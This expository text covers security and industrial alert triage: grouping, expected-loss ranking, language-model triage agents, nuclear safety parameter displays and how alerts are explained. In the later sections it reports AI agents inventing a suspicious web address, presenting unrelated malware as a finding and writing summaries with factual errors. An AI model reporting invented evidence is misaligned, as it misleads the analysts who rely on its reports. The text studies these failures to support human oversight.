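Grouping combines alerts with the same cause into a single incident, so that four robots queuing behind robot 17 don't add four more lines to the alert list. Simple software groups alerts by fixed rules, such as "same aisle, within two minutes". DeepCASE, a computer security system by van Ede and colleagues (2022), learns from data which alerts to group. A neural network summarises the events that preceded each alert, the software clusters alerts with similar histories, and an analyst labels a whole cluster at once. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* that DeepCASE cut analysts' workload by about 90%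 in its evaluation.

Grouping alerts saves work, but one wrong label closes every alert in the cluster. An attacker might also insert harmless-looking events so that the software groups an attack with alerts that analysts have already dismissed. In industrial plants, software often lists the earliest alarm in a group first, but a slow sensor can report the cause after its effects have set off other alarms.

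Before changing any of these rules, a plant can replay the past month's alarms with the change applied, as the IChemE Safety Centre suggests. This shows how many alarms would disappear. Replaying alarms from the days of past accidents would also show which useful warnings would be lost.

### Ranking by expected loss per minute

An operator has three alerts left and must choose which to check first. Alert A is probably a false alarm but would be serious if real, B is likely to be real but minor, and C would take a long time to check.

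| Alert | Chance it is real | Loss if real | Minutes to check | Expected loss | Expected loss per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 50,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 100 |
| B | 50% | 1,000 | 2 | 500 | 250 |
| C | 10% | 20,000 | 40 | 2,000 | 50 |

The last column uses the formula

score = *p* × *L* / *t*,

where *p* is the chance that the alert is real, *L* the loss if it is and nobody acts, and *t* the time needed to check it. It ranks the alerts B, A, C. Severity alone would give A, C, B, and probability alone would give B, C, A. Expected loss without the checking time would put C first, and the operator would then spend 40 minutes on it while A and B waited. Starting with B and A settles both in 12 minutes.

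The formula assumes that checking always reveals the truth, that the operator can then prevent the whole loss, and that the alerts are unrelated. It also leaves out deadlines. If alert C concerns a truck that leaves in 45 minutes, the operator has to start on it within five minutes, whatever its score. Plants allow for this by basing priority partly on the time available.

The formula's order may also not be the best one when the operator's time is limited. Suppose the operator has 42 minutes before the shift ends. An operator who follows the formula checks B and A, which covers 1,500 of expected loss. That leaves 30 minutes, too few for C. Checking B and C would take all 42 minutes and cover 2,500. It is a standard result in scheduling theory that the formula gives the best order when the operator will eventually check every alert and each real problem does damage at a steady rate until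 its alert is checked, with *L* as the damage per minute.

Rare catastrophes need a separate rule. Suppose alert D has a 1 in 100,000 chance of signalling a loss of 100 million and takes 20 minutes to check. Its score is 50, the same as C's, but nobody can estimate a chance that small from experience. If the true chance is ten times higher, D's score is 500 and it goes to the top of the list. If it is ten times lower, D goes to the bottom. The formula also treats one loss of 100 million as equal to 100,000 losses of 1,000, although the single loss might close the company or kill people. A control room can list the few kinds of alert that might signal a disaster and require someone to check each within a fixed time, whatever its score. The list has to stay short, for the same reason that only 5% of a plant's alarms should have high priority.

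Ranking can also hide an alert without anyone deciding to hide it. A low-scoring alert may never reach the top of the list if new alerts keep arriving above it. Raising an alert's score as it waits prevents this, as does having someone check a few alerts from the bottom of the list each day.

Security software often gives each alert a single score based on several signals, including its severity, the importance of the computer involved and the recent behaviour of that computer's user. Ndichu and colleagues cite earlier surveys that argue severity alone is an inadequate guide. They also found that most studies of ranking measure how well a system separates real alerts from false ones, rather than whether it puts the important ones first. A system can make that separation accurately and still rank a serious attack below minor ones.

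### Adding context and choosing a person

After ranking, software attaches what an operator would otherwise have to look up, such as who owns the machine, what changed recently and how colleagues dealt with similar alerts. Missing context can make a serious alert look ordinary, for example when the company's inventory doesn't record that a server holds the payroll. Past decisions can also mislead. An operator who sees that similar alerts were closed as harmless 12 times can be led to close the next one too, whether or not anyone investigated the first 12 properly.

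Finally, the alert has to go to someone with the time, skill and permission to deal with it. It can be lost at this step even if every earlier one has worked. On the afternoon before the Toledo fire, managers and engineers met to discuss ways to stabilise the tower. One of them wrote an email summarising the meeting but never sent it, and the CSB found no evidence that the agreed actions reached the night shift. The sender should therefore remain responsible for an alert until the recipient accepts it, especially at a change of shift.

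### Security operations centres

A security operations centre (SOC) is a team that watches an organisation's computers for signs of attack. Its first-line analysts either close each alert or escalate it to more experienced colleagues. Many of their false alarms come from detectors that worked as designed. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, describe "benign triggers", in which a rule correctly matches a suspicious pattern but the activity is legitimate in that organisation. For example, either an intruder or the IT department may have scanned the network, and an analyst needs local knowledge to tell which.

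*99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) is a qualitative study of analysts' views of such alarms, so it cannot establish a false-positive rate, though later papers sometimes treat its title as a measurement. *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025), for example, cites it as evidence that rates approach 99%. The study is better evidence of how analysts cope. As Ndichu and colleagues summarise it, analysts write blanket suppression rules, skim by severity and depend too much on the scores their tools supply, which leaves gaps that a skilled attacker can use. For the rate, Ndichu and colleagues cite a later measurement at one large centre, where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to real attacks.

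The survey covers 119 publications from 2015 to 2026, including 87 core studies, and grades each by where its evidence was gathered. Few of the core studies tested a system in a working security centre. Most of the others used public benchmarks or simulations, especially those on grouping alerts into attacks. The field results are encouraging but narrow. A screening system reduced false positives by 53% in one company's logs, but its developers did not follow it over time. Studies of filters in real use also seldom test common defences against attacks disguised to look harmless.

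### How language models triage alerts

The newest systems use language models, AI models that read and write text, to investigate alerts much as an analyst would. CORTEX divides the work among several AI agents, one of which coordinates the others. A second agent reads the alert and chooses from seven set investigations, such as ones for new user accounts or suspicious logins. Separate agents then query logs and user records and apply a test for each investigation. One test checks whether the same account logged in from places more than 500 miles apart in less time than the journey would take. A final agent combines the findings into a report and escalates the alert if any investigation warrants it.

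Wei and colleagues tested CORTEX on investigations from working security centres, drawn from a collection of several thousand. The reported false-positive rate was 29.8% for a single model that only read the alert, 24.9% for a single model that could also query the same tools as CORTEX, and 14.2% for CORTEX. For alerts that needed action, the F1 score, which combines precision and the detection rate on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.66 for the tool-using model and 0.78 for CORTEX.

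These results don't show how many real threats CORTEX closed, which is the most important number. The paper defines a detection rate but doesn't report one, and an F1 score of 0.78 is consistent with missing anywhere from none to 36% of the threats. It is also unclear what the false-positive rate measures, because the paper describes it as computed on "non-actionable predictions" that turned out wrong. Read literally, those would be wrongly closed alerts rather than false alarms.

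CORTEX is also slow, taking a median of 152 seconds per alert, compared with 45 for the single model with tools. In *Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models to justify each decision in three to five short points, and report 41% less delay than with long written reasoning. They also report 94.2% accuracy in grading risk, but readers can't tell from that figure alone how many attacks the models missed.

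*REFINE* (Chen, Long and Wang, 2026) describes a system designed mainly to avoid missing threats. The system writes and revises a document of instructions, called a skill, for an AI agent that triages one type of alert. A language model drafts the skill after reading 100 past alerts and the analysts' decisions on them. The agent then tries the skill on batches of five alerts, chosen to favour threats it missed, and the model revises the skill based on the errors. A revised skill goes forward only if it catches every threat in its batch. At the end, the system keeps the most accurate skill that catches every threat in the 100 alerts. If no skill does, people continue to triage all the alerts.

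Chen and colleagues tested the skills on 150 later alerts of each of four types, all from one large company's security centre, and averaged the results of three runs. The agent caught every threat in three of the types. It caught 80.7% in the fourth, suspicious programs running on computers, missing about 12 of the 60 threats in an average run. Two other methods for improving an agent's instructions caught 49% and 58% of the threats in that type.

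The three perfect results differ in strength because they rest on 66, 19 and only five threats. A system that misses 45% of threats would still catch five out of five about one time in 20. REFINE also became much less useful on alerts about stolen login credentials. The agent closed about 90% of the harmless alerts from the first period but only 47% of the later ones, mostly because employees had started using programs that the skill did not cover. It sent the unfamiliar cases to people, which takes up their time but is safer than closing real threats by mistake.

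### What investigations miss

Tsegai and colleagues (October 2026) examined why language models miss attacks. They took four days of activity from a public dataset, generated on a simulated company network with scripted users and attacks, and replayed it through real security software. They sampled 1,247 of the resulting alerts, including 225 caused by the simulated attack. They then compared five common ways of organising an AI agent's work, all using GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. The agent began with one alert, searched the records for evidence, and then closed or escalated the alert.

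The best of the five missed 40.4% of the attack alerts and the worst 70.2%. The best was also the simplest, an agent that made at most three searches and then decided. More work often made things worse:

- **Empty searches.** When every search came back empty, an agent that chose its searches one by one closed 98.6% of the attack alerts, compared with 30.3% when a search found something. An empty search may only mean that the agent looked in the wrong place.
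- **Self-review.** Agents that reviewed their own decisions broke more than they fixed. One method corrected 16 errors and introduced 79, and another corrected 25 and introduced 132.
- **Effort before closing.** Four of the five methods had found fewer records when they closed an alert than when they escalated one, although a closed alert may never get a second look.

The researchers then built AIDA, which separates these tasks. A "Strategist" decides what to search for, and a plain program runs the searches and records the results. The program marks an empty search as a gap in the evidence, not as a sign that the activity was harmless. The Strategist then commits to a decision and cites its evidence. An "Adversary" that cannot see the Strategist's reasoning challenges the decision, and a "Judge" rules on it or asks for more evidence. Escalating an alert requires concrete evidence of an attack.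 Closing one requires either positive evidence that the activity was harmless or a sufficiently thorough search.

AIDA missed seven of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%), sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, and cost about 11 cents per alert. On a subset of 300 alerts, the Strategist alone caught the same share of attacks as the full system, 92.6%. In the main test, the Judge overruled the Strategist 31 times, each time correctly closing a harmless alert. The review therefore reduced false alarms, but the gain in attacks caught probably came from how the Strategist gathered and weighed evidence.

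The test was also easier than it looks, because two detection rules for web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones. A filter that escalated everything from those two rules and closed everything else would have caught 97.8% of the attack alerts with no false alarms, beating AIDA on both measures. Nobody could have known this in advance, but it means the scores depend mainly on how a system treats one kind of alert. AIDA missed four of the other five attack alerts, including one of the two in which the intruder gained greater privileges on a computer. Five alerts are too few to estimate a rate, but they are the kind of rare, serious case that a ranking formula also handles badly.

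AIDA caught 19 of 20 attack alerts in a second simulated attack from the same dataset, which used more varied methods. For the one it missed, the Strategist searched for a web address that appeared only once and found nothing except the original alert. The Adversary and the Judge worked from the same incomplete evidence and agreed to close the alert.

### Checking the alerts that software closes

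Closing alerts automatically reduces analysts' work. AIDA would have removed four-fifths of their queue. But any remaining errors are then among the closed alerts, which nobody normally checks. When analysts fall behind, a manager can count the unread alerts, but wrongly closed alerts don't appear in that count.

Of the alerts AIDA closed, 99.3% were harmless. This common measure is of limited use because 82% of all the alerts in the test were harmless.

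A better check is to have people re-examine a sample of the closed alerts. In Chen and colleagues' design, one missed threat in the sample triggers a rewrite of the skill, based on recent alerts. The sample has to be large, though. Suppose software closes 5,000 alerts a week and ten of them are real attacks. If an analyst rechecks 200 at random, there is about a two-in-three chance that the sample contains none of the ten. A 95% chance of finding at least one would require checking about 1,300. As a rule of thumb, if *n* randomly chosen alerts contain no missed attack, the true share could still be as high as 3/*n*. So even if a sample of 200 contains none, the miss rate could be as high as 1.5%, or 75 missed attacks a week.

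Analysts can find more errors by concentrating on closures that are likely to be wrong, such as those where every search came back empty or the alert involved an unfamiliar program. They still need some random checks, because a targeted sample can't be used to estimate how common errors are overall. Analysts should not see the software's verdict before deciding. Mixing in some alerts known to be real measures how many of them analysts miss, which matters because people overlook rare targets.

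The reviewers may also miss the same attacks as the software. REFINE learns from the decisions of a company's own analysts, so if they have always closed a certain kind of attack as harmless, it will learn to do the same, and those analysts will approve the closures when they check them. Attacks discovered in other ways, such as through a customer's complaint or an outside investigator, provide an independent test, because the team can search the closed alerts for warnings of each one. Both checks find a miss only after the software has closed the alert, so people should keep reading every alert in any category where a single miss could be catastrophic.

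## What should a monitoring display show?

An operator who opens an alert also needs to know the state of the rest of the system. So does an operator who has had no alerts for an hour, because an undetected problem produces no alerts. At Three Mile Island, the crew had a wall of lit alarms but no short summary of the reactor's condition. In 1980 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) told every nuclear plant in the country to install such a summary, called the safety parameter display system. Its history is useful because the NRC specified the display, required it and then checked how it was working.

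### The safety parameter display system

A nuclear plant's Safety Parameter Display System (SPDS) is a screen, or a small group of screens, showing the few readings operators need to judge whether the reactor is safe. The NRC compared it to the basic instruments a pilot uses to check how an aircraft is flying. The requirements come from Supplement 1 to NUREG-0737, the NRC's list of changes that plants had to make after the Three Mile Island accident. According to the text reprinted in the NRC's *Human Factors Review Guidelines for the Safety Parameter Display System (SPDS)* (1984), the display must cover five "critical safety functions".

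| Critical safety function | What the crew needs to know |
|---|---|
| Reactivity control | Is the nuclear chain reaction under control? |
| Core cooling and heat removal | Is heat leaving the core and the water around it? |
| Reactor coolant system integrity | Are the vessel and pipes that hold the coolant intact? |
| Radioactivity control | Is radioactive material staying where it belongs? |
| Containment conditions | Is the building around the reactor within its limits? |

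The NRC let each plant choose the readings but required it to justify the choice in a written analysis. The display had to run continuously, sit where the crew could conveniently see it, and be easy to understand. It is read-only, so operators can change which page it shows, but they run the reactor from the ordinary controls. Plants also had to isolate it electrically from the safety systems so that a fault in the display could not interfere with them.

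The NRC held the display to a lower standard than the ordinary instruments because it only supplements them. The display did not have to survive an earthquake or keep working after any single part failed, so plants had to write procedures for judging the reactor's safety with and without it, and train operators to handle accidents both ways.

### Displays that operators would not use

In mid-1985, NRC staff surveyed six plants, chosen to represent the main types of reactor and display. Orders or licence conditions required five of them to have a working display, and all five had declared that they did. The display was not operational at two of those five, according to NRC's *Information Notice No. 86-10* (1986).

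Three of the six plants had serious trouble keeping the display available. One person told the staff that the system had "never run for twenty-four hours straight without a failure". Displays at half of the plants showed invalid readings or alarms that could mislead the crew, mostly because nobody had kept the software up to date with the plant. For example, someone had changed the level at which an alarm should sound without updating the display.

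Some operators said they did not trust the display and would not use it under any circumstances. The NRC thought operators were justified in avoiding displays that gave unreliable data. Distrust seemed worse at plants where operators had not actively helped design the display.

At one plant, the display took from three seconds to several minutes to respond to a command. Users generally interpret a delay of more than ten seconds as a breakdown, and may make things worse by pressing more keys. At another plant, people outside the control room routinely changed or interrupted what the crew was looking at without the crew's knowledge.

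Other faults were mainly organizational. At three plants, nobody had defined the display's role in an emergency, and the staff could not identify a main user. Several senior managers at one plant considered the display optional, and the operators there did not know who, if anyone, was supposed to watch it.

Larger reviews confirmed that these problems were common. By 1988 the NRC had carried out about 50 audits. About 70% of the displays that plants had declared operational failed at least one basic requirement, according to *Safety parameter display systems*, a ten-year retrospective in the journal *Nuclear Safety*. In April 1989 the NRC sent all plants a letter, *Task Action Plan Item I.D.2*, saying that a "large percentage" of the designs it had evaluated at 57 reactor units fell short. The letter named only 12 units with a display that staff had verified as fully satisfactory. With it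 the NRC enclosed NUREG-1342, a report on which design features it had accepted or rejected and why. The NRC gave most plants 90 days to certify their displays, promise changes or explain why they could do neither. It also noted that a relatively simple display could meet the requirements.

The audits show that a plant's declaration that its display was working was poor evidence that it was. They uncovered no serious safety concerns, however, and a display could fail a requirement and still be useful. The audits measured compliance, not whether crews handled emergencies better with the display. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) standard for such displays, *Functional Design Criteria for a Safety Parameter Display System* (1988), is still active.

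### Situation awareness

Even a display that works as designed can leave an operator with the wrong idea of what is happening. Researchers call an accurate, current understanding of events situation awareness. The engineer Mica Endsley, whose definition is the most widely used, divided it into three levels: perceiving the relevant elements of a situation, understanding what they mean, and projecting what they will do in the near future. In the warehouse, the operator reaches the first level on seeing that robot 17 has stopped, the second on realising that it is holding up goods for the truck, and the third on foreseeing that the truck will leave without them.

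An operator can succeed at one level and fail at the next. The crew at Three Mile Island, for example, perceived the water in the sump but did not understand what it meant. A display that shows every reading correctly supports only the first level, perception, and leaves operators to work out the rest themselves.

### Functions before components

A display organised by components shows the state of each pump and valve, while one organised by functions first shows whether the core is being cooled and lets the operator open a page about the cooling equipment. In a warehouse, the top line of a display organised by functions might read "three o'clock truck: 38 of 40 items on time", with the robots responsible for the other two items on the page below. Organising the display this way gives the operator some of the second level of awareness directly.

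A monitoring display should show the readings behind a summary as well as the summary itself, because the summary can be wrong if the rule that produces it is wrong. The NRC considered a single status light for each safety function inadequate because operators also need the underlying variables to make their own assessment.

*Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design* (Lau, Jamieson and colleagues, 2008) reports the best test of something close to this principle. Six licensed crews worked in a realistic simulator of their own type of reactor, with three kinds of display for the turbine side of the plant. Two kinds used mimic diagrams, which are drawings of the pipes, pumps and valves. The third followed ecological interface design, which starts by analysing what the plant has to achieve and the physical constraints on it. Its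 screens included graphics of mass and energy flows, such as heat lost and gained.

Each crew went through six scenarios, three with faults that plant procedures covered and three with faults they did not. An expert scored the operators' actions against solutions prepared in advance, and the researchers adjusted the scores for workload. The ecological displays had a marked advantage only in the scenarios that procedures did not cover, during the five to ten minutes before the first alarm. In the other conditions, the choice of display made little difference.

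This benefit is narrow, but it comes when the operator has no alert to rely on. The theory behind the displays also predicted an advantage after the alarm, but none appeared. With only six turbine operators, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. The ecological displays changed both the graphics and the information, so the benefit may not have come from the emphasis on functions.

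### Measured state and commanded state

The valve light at Three Mile Island showed only the commanded state. A safer display also shows the measured state, for example "commanded: closed; measured: open". If there is no sensor, the measured entry should read "not measured", so the operator knows to look for other evidence.

Measurements can also be wrong. The NRC suggested comparing duplicate sensors before displaying a value, and using equations to check related variables against each other. For example, if a valve reads open but the flow meter behind it reads zero, the readings need checking. The display should then label each reading as validated, unvalidated or invalid. It should not hide all the doubtful readings, because a trained operator may still learn something from an unvalidated one. The equations can also give wrong answers. One that assumes the coolant is entirely liquid will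 do so once the coolant starts to boil, which is when the crew most needs a correct reading.

Operators also need to know which equipment is out of service. The NRC considered requiring more plants to display which safety systems staff had bypassed or could not use. According to the NRC's *Task I.D*, its analysts assumed that this would reduce operator errors by about 2% on average and estimated the cost at $48.6 million for 71 plants. They acknowledged that the real benefit could be very different. The NRC closed the issue without a new requirement.

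### Age, trend and failure

A monitoring display should show how old its values are. Suppose robot 17's radio fails at 2:10. At 2:30, the map still shows the robot in aisle 6 with an 80% charge, exactly as it would if the robot had stopped there. If the map also showed "Last heard from 20 minutes ago", the operator would know that the robot's real position is unknown. How old a value can safely be depends on how fast it changes. A robot moving at 1.5 metres a second may be 15 metres from where it was ten seconds ago, but its battery level will have hardly changed.

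Trends support the third level of awareness. Suppose two tanks are both 70% full, but one has been steady all day while the other is rising by two percentage points a minute and will be full in 15 minutes. A display that shows only current levels makes them look the same. The NRC asked for trends as well as values, and generally preferred trends to a figure for the rate of change. When a reading swings up and down, its rate of change keeps switching between positive and negative, whereas a curve makes the swing obvious.

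The NRC also recommended marking the safe limits beside each variable and using patterns that distort as the plant approaches an unsafe state. Its example formats ranged from bar charts to the Chernoff face, a cartoon face whose features change with the data.

A frozen display can look the same as a working display of a stable plant. The NRC suggested, among other solutions, a clock in the corner of the screen that advances only while the system is working properly, so a stopped clock means the display has failed. This is simple, but an operator on a long, quiet watch may not notice that a small clock has stopped. Turning the whole screen grey would be harder to miss. The clock would also keep running if a single sensor failed, so the display still needs to show how old each value is.

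### Highlighting based on simulated gaze

A display that highlights every dangerous reading soon has the same problem as a plant with too many alarms. In *Intelligent support for Human Oversight*, Klößner, Belo and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this by training software to highlight only what the operator does not already know.

They trained it on a simulated operator who watches four delivery drones, each with eight readings such as battery level and wind speed. At each step, the readings change and the software chooses which ones to highlight. A model of human gaze, adjusted using data from people doing similar monitoring, then picks one reading for the operator to look at. The operator learns its current value but keeps the old values for the other 31, which gradually go out of date. The software learns by trial and error to maximise

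score = −Σ *w* × |actual value − believed value| − 500 × (number of highlights),

where the sum covers all 32 readings and *w* is the importance of each. Whether a rotor works has a weight of 100, while the distance to the drone's target has a weight of 1. A working rotor counts as 1 and a failed one as 0, so a wrong belief about a rotor costs 100 points per step. Even if the operator looks at a highlight immediately, highlighting the rotor is therefore worthwhile only if the operator would otherwise stay wrong for more than five steps.

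In one simulated episode, a drone met dangerous winds while its failed rotor was recovering. The software highlighted the rotor, then removed the highlight after the simulated operator had looked at the wind speed and then the rotor. It left the wind speed unmarked, although the wind was still dangerous, because the operator had already seen the reading. In other episodes, the software did not add a highlight that would probably have helped.

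Klößner and colleagues had not tested the system with people. Its main weakness is that it treats looking at a reading as knowing it, so Bainbridge's operators who wrote down numbers without noticing them would count as fully informed. If the gaze model wrongly predicts that an operator has seen the wind speed, the software won't highlight it. Designers could reduce this risk by always highlighting a short list of critical readings.

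### Graded warnings for a drone pilot

A display can also let operators adjust the warnings themselves. *Edge-Native, Behavior-Adaptive Drone System for Wildlife Monitoring* (Kline, Katole and colleagues, 2025) presents an interface for people who use drones to film zebras, giraffes and wild horses. When a drone comes too close, the animals raise their heads more often and may run, which stresses them and ruins the footage. A pilot cannot fly the drone and watch every animal at once, so software identifies what each animal is doing and calculates the share of the herd with their heads up.

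| Share of the herd with heads up | Warning |
|---|---|
| Less than half the threshold | Green indicator |
| Between half the threshold and the threshold | Yellow indicator, no sound |
| Above the threshold | Red indicator and one chime |
| Above the threshold for more than ten seconds | Flashing prompt |

The pilot sets the threshold with a slider because some animals are more nervous than others. Kline and colleagues suggest about 50% for herds used to people and 20% for those that are not. In a group of four animals, a 20% threshold means that a single raised head triggers the red warning. The warning appears only after three consecutive video frames exceed the threshold. Three frames last a tenth of a second, which is long enough to filter out momentary software errors but not a zebra's routine look around. If the software cannot confidently detect any animals, it notifies the pilot.

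Kline and colleagues replayed recordings of seven missions. The animals fled in four of them, and the software detected raised heads 22 to 91 seconds beforehand, or 51 seconds on average. Using simulated pilot responses, the researchers estimated that 82.8% of the video frames would have been usable if pilots had responded to each warning within five seconds, compared with 71.9% in the missions flown by hand. They ran no live trials, and they acknowledge that recordings cannot show whether an earlier response would have stopped the animals from running. They also don't report how many red warnings came when the herd stayed calm, so the false-alarm rate is unknown.

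### What people overseeing an AI grader wanted

The layout of a display also affects what operators think their job is. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), held four workshops with a total of 12 psychologists and computer scientists with grading experience. Each participant had 20 minutes to check an AI model's grades for 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds per answer.

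Most participants began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's. They soon found this inefficient and frustrating, and several felt the AI had only given them extra work. One participant knew the task was to oversee the AI, but said the format of the answers had brought back old grading habits. On reflection, the groups preferred to check only some answers, such as those with no marks or full marks, or those where a grading mistake might make a student fail.

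Faas and colleagues identified four needs: a clear role, an understanding of how the AI reached its grades and where it was weak, a meaningful contribution, and contact with other people or with the AI. When the participants then drew interfaces on paper, all four groups added ways to sort or group the answers. Some added confidence scores or highlighted the words that had earned marks. One group wanted a "Board of Shame" for sharing funny answers with other graders, and another wanted a penguin that danced when a student did well.

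These drawings are evidence of what 12 people wanted after a short, unfamiliar task. Nobody built the interfaces or measured whether they would help people find more errors, and some features might lead people to find fewer. The researchers warn that a human-like AI could bias the person checking it. Sorting by confidence would also draw attention away from any mistakes the AI was confident about.

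Leaving out the "accept" button beside each answer is a simple idea and may be the most useful one, because such buttons prompt the operator to judge every answer. Two of the groups did this and provided only a single button to finish the whole task. One of them also separated finding errors from fixing them.

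## What should an explanation of an alert say, and does it help?

A display can show that something is unusual and still leave the operator to work out what happened. Designers add explanations to help with that, but the word covers four different things: why the detector fired, what is happening in the world, why it matters and what to check next. Suppose a company's security software raises this alert overnight:

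`RULE 4127 EXFIL sev=HIGH score=0.87 user=mkeller geo=PT new_geo=1 mfa=ok t=02:14 obj=FIN-SHARE op=download n=1842 avg30d=40`

| Question | Explanation of this alert |
|---|---|
| Why did the detector fire? | The login came from a country new to the account, which then downloaded more than 20 times its usual number of files |
| What is happening? | Either an intruder is copying finance files, or the account's owner is working while travelling |
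| Why does it matter? | The files contain the bank details of 600 employees |
| What should the operator check next? | Whether the owner made the login |

Software can answer the first question from its own rules and settings. The other three need facts from outside the detector, such as what the folder contains and where the employee is. An engineer who wants to reduce false alarms needs to know why the detector fired, but an operator responding to the alert mostly needs the answers to the other three questions.

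In *LLMs in the SOC*, Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025) studied 3,090 questions that 45 security analysts asked a language model over ten months. The analysts used it mainly to make sense of data and build context. According to Ndichu and colleagues, the largest group of questions, 31%, were about computer commands, including what a given command does.

### The alert in plain language

A better version of the overnight alert might read:

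> **Possible theft of finance files through M. Keller's account**
>
> At 02:14, someone signed in to the account from Portugal, a country new to this account (open sign-in record). The password and phone code were correct. Over the next 40 minutes, the account downloaded 1,842 files from the finance folder (open download log). It normally downloads about 40 a day.
>
> The folder holds the bank details of 600 employees.
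>
> **Innocent explanation:** Keller may be travelling and preparing for Monday's audit. This system has no access to travel records.
>
> **Uncertainty:** Of the last 50 alerts from this rule, 6 were real. The records do not show who signed in or where the files are now.
>
> **Next check:** Phone Keller on the number in the staff directory. If Keller did not sign in, or does not answer within ten minutes, escalate to the incident lead, who can lock the account. If Keller did sign in, ask the audit manager whether the work required these files.

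The text says "someone signed in" because a log can show which account someone used but not who typed the password. "Keller signed in from Portugal" would assume that it was Keller, which is the main question the operator has to look into. The text mentions the correct phone code because it is evidence against an intruder, though not conclusive. It includes the usual 40 files a day so that the operator has something to compare 1,842 with.

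The innocent explanation for an alert should be specific enough for the operator to check. "This may be a false positive" is true of every alert, so it gives the operator nothing to check. Some experimental evidence supports showing the alternative. In a pilot study for *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), people judged whether beer reviews were positive or negative, with advice from an AI. One version highlighted the words that supported the AI's answer, and another also highlighted the words that supported the opposite answer. Highlighting only the AI's side made people more likely to follow it when it was wrong, and the effect was weaker when they saw both sides. However, people who saw only the AI's side did better overall, so including the alternative may worsen overall performance.

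The rewritten alert leaves out the score of 0.87, which an operator could easily read as an 87% chance of theft. Only 6 of the last 50 such alerts, or 12%, were real. That count also reflects how often people at this company travel and download a lot of files, which the detector may not account for.

The next check is a phone call because an intruder who controls the account may be reading Keller's email. If Keller confirms the login, that rules out a stolen password but not theft by Keller, so the audit manager gets a call too. The alert doesn't describe the rule that fired, because that description belongs one click away, for the engineer who maintains the rule.

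### How software produces explanations

The simplest explanation is text that someone wrote when they created the rule, such as "new country and more than 20 times the usual downloads". This text describes a fixed rule exactly, but it is the same for every alert the rule raises, so it can't help an operator tell Keller's case from the last 50.

Many detectors learn from past data instead of following written rules, so engineers often explain their alerts with feature attribution, which estimates how much each input contributed to the score. Suppose the average event scores 0.05 and Keller's scores 0.87. SHAP divides the difference of 0.82 among the inputs, for example +0.52 for the number of files, +0.21 for the new country, +0.11 for the hour and −0.02 for the correct phone code. LIME makes many small changes to the event, records how the score changes, and fits a simple model to the results.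 Both methods explain the detector's score, not the reason for the activity. The number of files would raise the score just as much in an audit as in a theft.

A contrast compares the event with something else, such as the account's normal behaviour or a counterfactual, the nearest version of the event that would not have set off the alert. A counterfactual explanation might read, "With fewer than 800 files, there would have been no alert." Ndichu and colleagues consider counterfactuals well suited to security work because they suggest what to investigate. Comparisons with the user's coworkers can be even more useful. If everyone on Keller's audit team had downloaded about 1,800 files that week, the innocent explanation would look much stronger.

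Language models can read the alert and the surrounding records and write all four kinds of explanation in prose. But unlike a fixed text or a table of attributions, these explanations can describe events that never happened.

### Faithfulness and invented evidence

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) defines a faithful explanation as one that accurately represents how the model reached its output. SHAP and LIME only approximate the models they describe, so their explanations may not be faithful. A language model's account of its own decision may be even less faithful, because the model can write an equally convincing paragraph whether or not its answer is right.

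An explanation such as "The score was high because the login came from Portugal" can be faithful to the detector even when the alert is a false alarm. Fok and Weld argue that faithfulness matters for debugging a model but is largely irrelevant to someone deciding a single case, who needs to know whether the answer is correct. A record showing that Keller's own laptop made the login would help the operator even if the detector had never used that record. The interface should still label it as additional evidence, or the engineer will think the detector took it into account.

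A well-written summary can still be wrong. A language model might summarize the overnight alert as "An attacker used stolen credentials to access Keller's account from Portugal and sent 1,842 payroll files to an external server." The log contains no evidence of an attacker, stolen credentials or an external server. The summary also omits the correct phone code, the one fact suggesting the login was legitimate.

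In *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, Kramer, Rosique and colleagues (2025) studied summaries of security investigations, using 50 real incidents and 18 security analysts. Language models working alone omitted critical details in 35% of cases and introduced factual errors in 42%. When analysts and models worked together, the analysts needed less effort, and the summaries became more readable and consistent.

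Later models still make such mistakes in everyday use. Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, built an AI agent that investigates alerts at a university's security centre and drafts reports on them, then studied how six experienced analysts used it on 108 alerts. In one report, the agent named a suspicious web address that appeared neither in the alert nor in any search result. The address fitted the pattern the alert described, and the analyst had to ask where it came from to discover that the agent had made it up.

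In another case, the alert included a link to background reading about a known piece of malware. The agent reported this malware as though someone had found it on the computer under investigation. Everything the agent said about the malware could have been accurate, but nothing connected it to that computer.

### Links to the raw records

The first version of the university's agent described its search results in text. The analysts didn't want to rely on it even when it was correct, and one insisted on repeating every search by hand. Banstola and colleagues then added screenshots of the pages behind each search. An ordinary program took the screenshots, and the language model couldn't fake one because it could only produce text.

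Analysts used the agent on three alerts in the four weeks before the change. In the following nine weeks they used it on 105, and kept at least one of its screenshots in 90% of the reports on those alerts. The researchers also noticed a clear change in attitude. But three alerts are too few for a proper comparison, and the agent's instructions also changed during the study. The figures measure use, not accuracy, because nobody independently reinvestigated the alerts.

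A genuine screenshot can support a false conclusion. In the malware case, the agent looked up the malware in a public database, which would produce a real page about the program even though nobody had found it on the computer. An explanation therefore has to link each claim to the record that would show whether it is true. The claim "This computer ran the malware" needs a link to the list of programs the computer ran, and the agent's own draft reported no match in that list.

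The analysts in this study used the agent's evidence more often than they accepted its judgement. They used some or all of its text in 91% of their reports, but agreed with its verdict in only 67%. Of the 40 alerts it called uncertain, they closed 26 as harmless. Fifteen of those came from one pattern that students on the network often produced when running their own devices. The agent had no record of how common this was, but the analysts knew from experience. A line such as "6 of the last 50 were real" would give the agent and new staff some of that knowledge.

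In about a quarter of the reports, analysts deleted the agent's statement of uncertainty before filing. They may have been right about the alert, but a later reader would not learn that the evidence had been incomplete.

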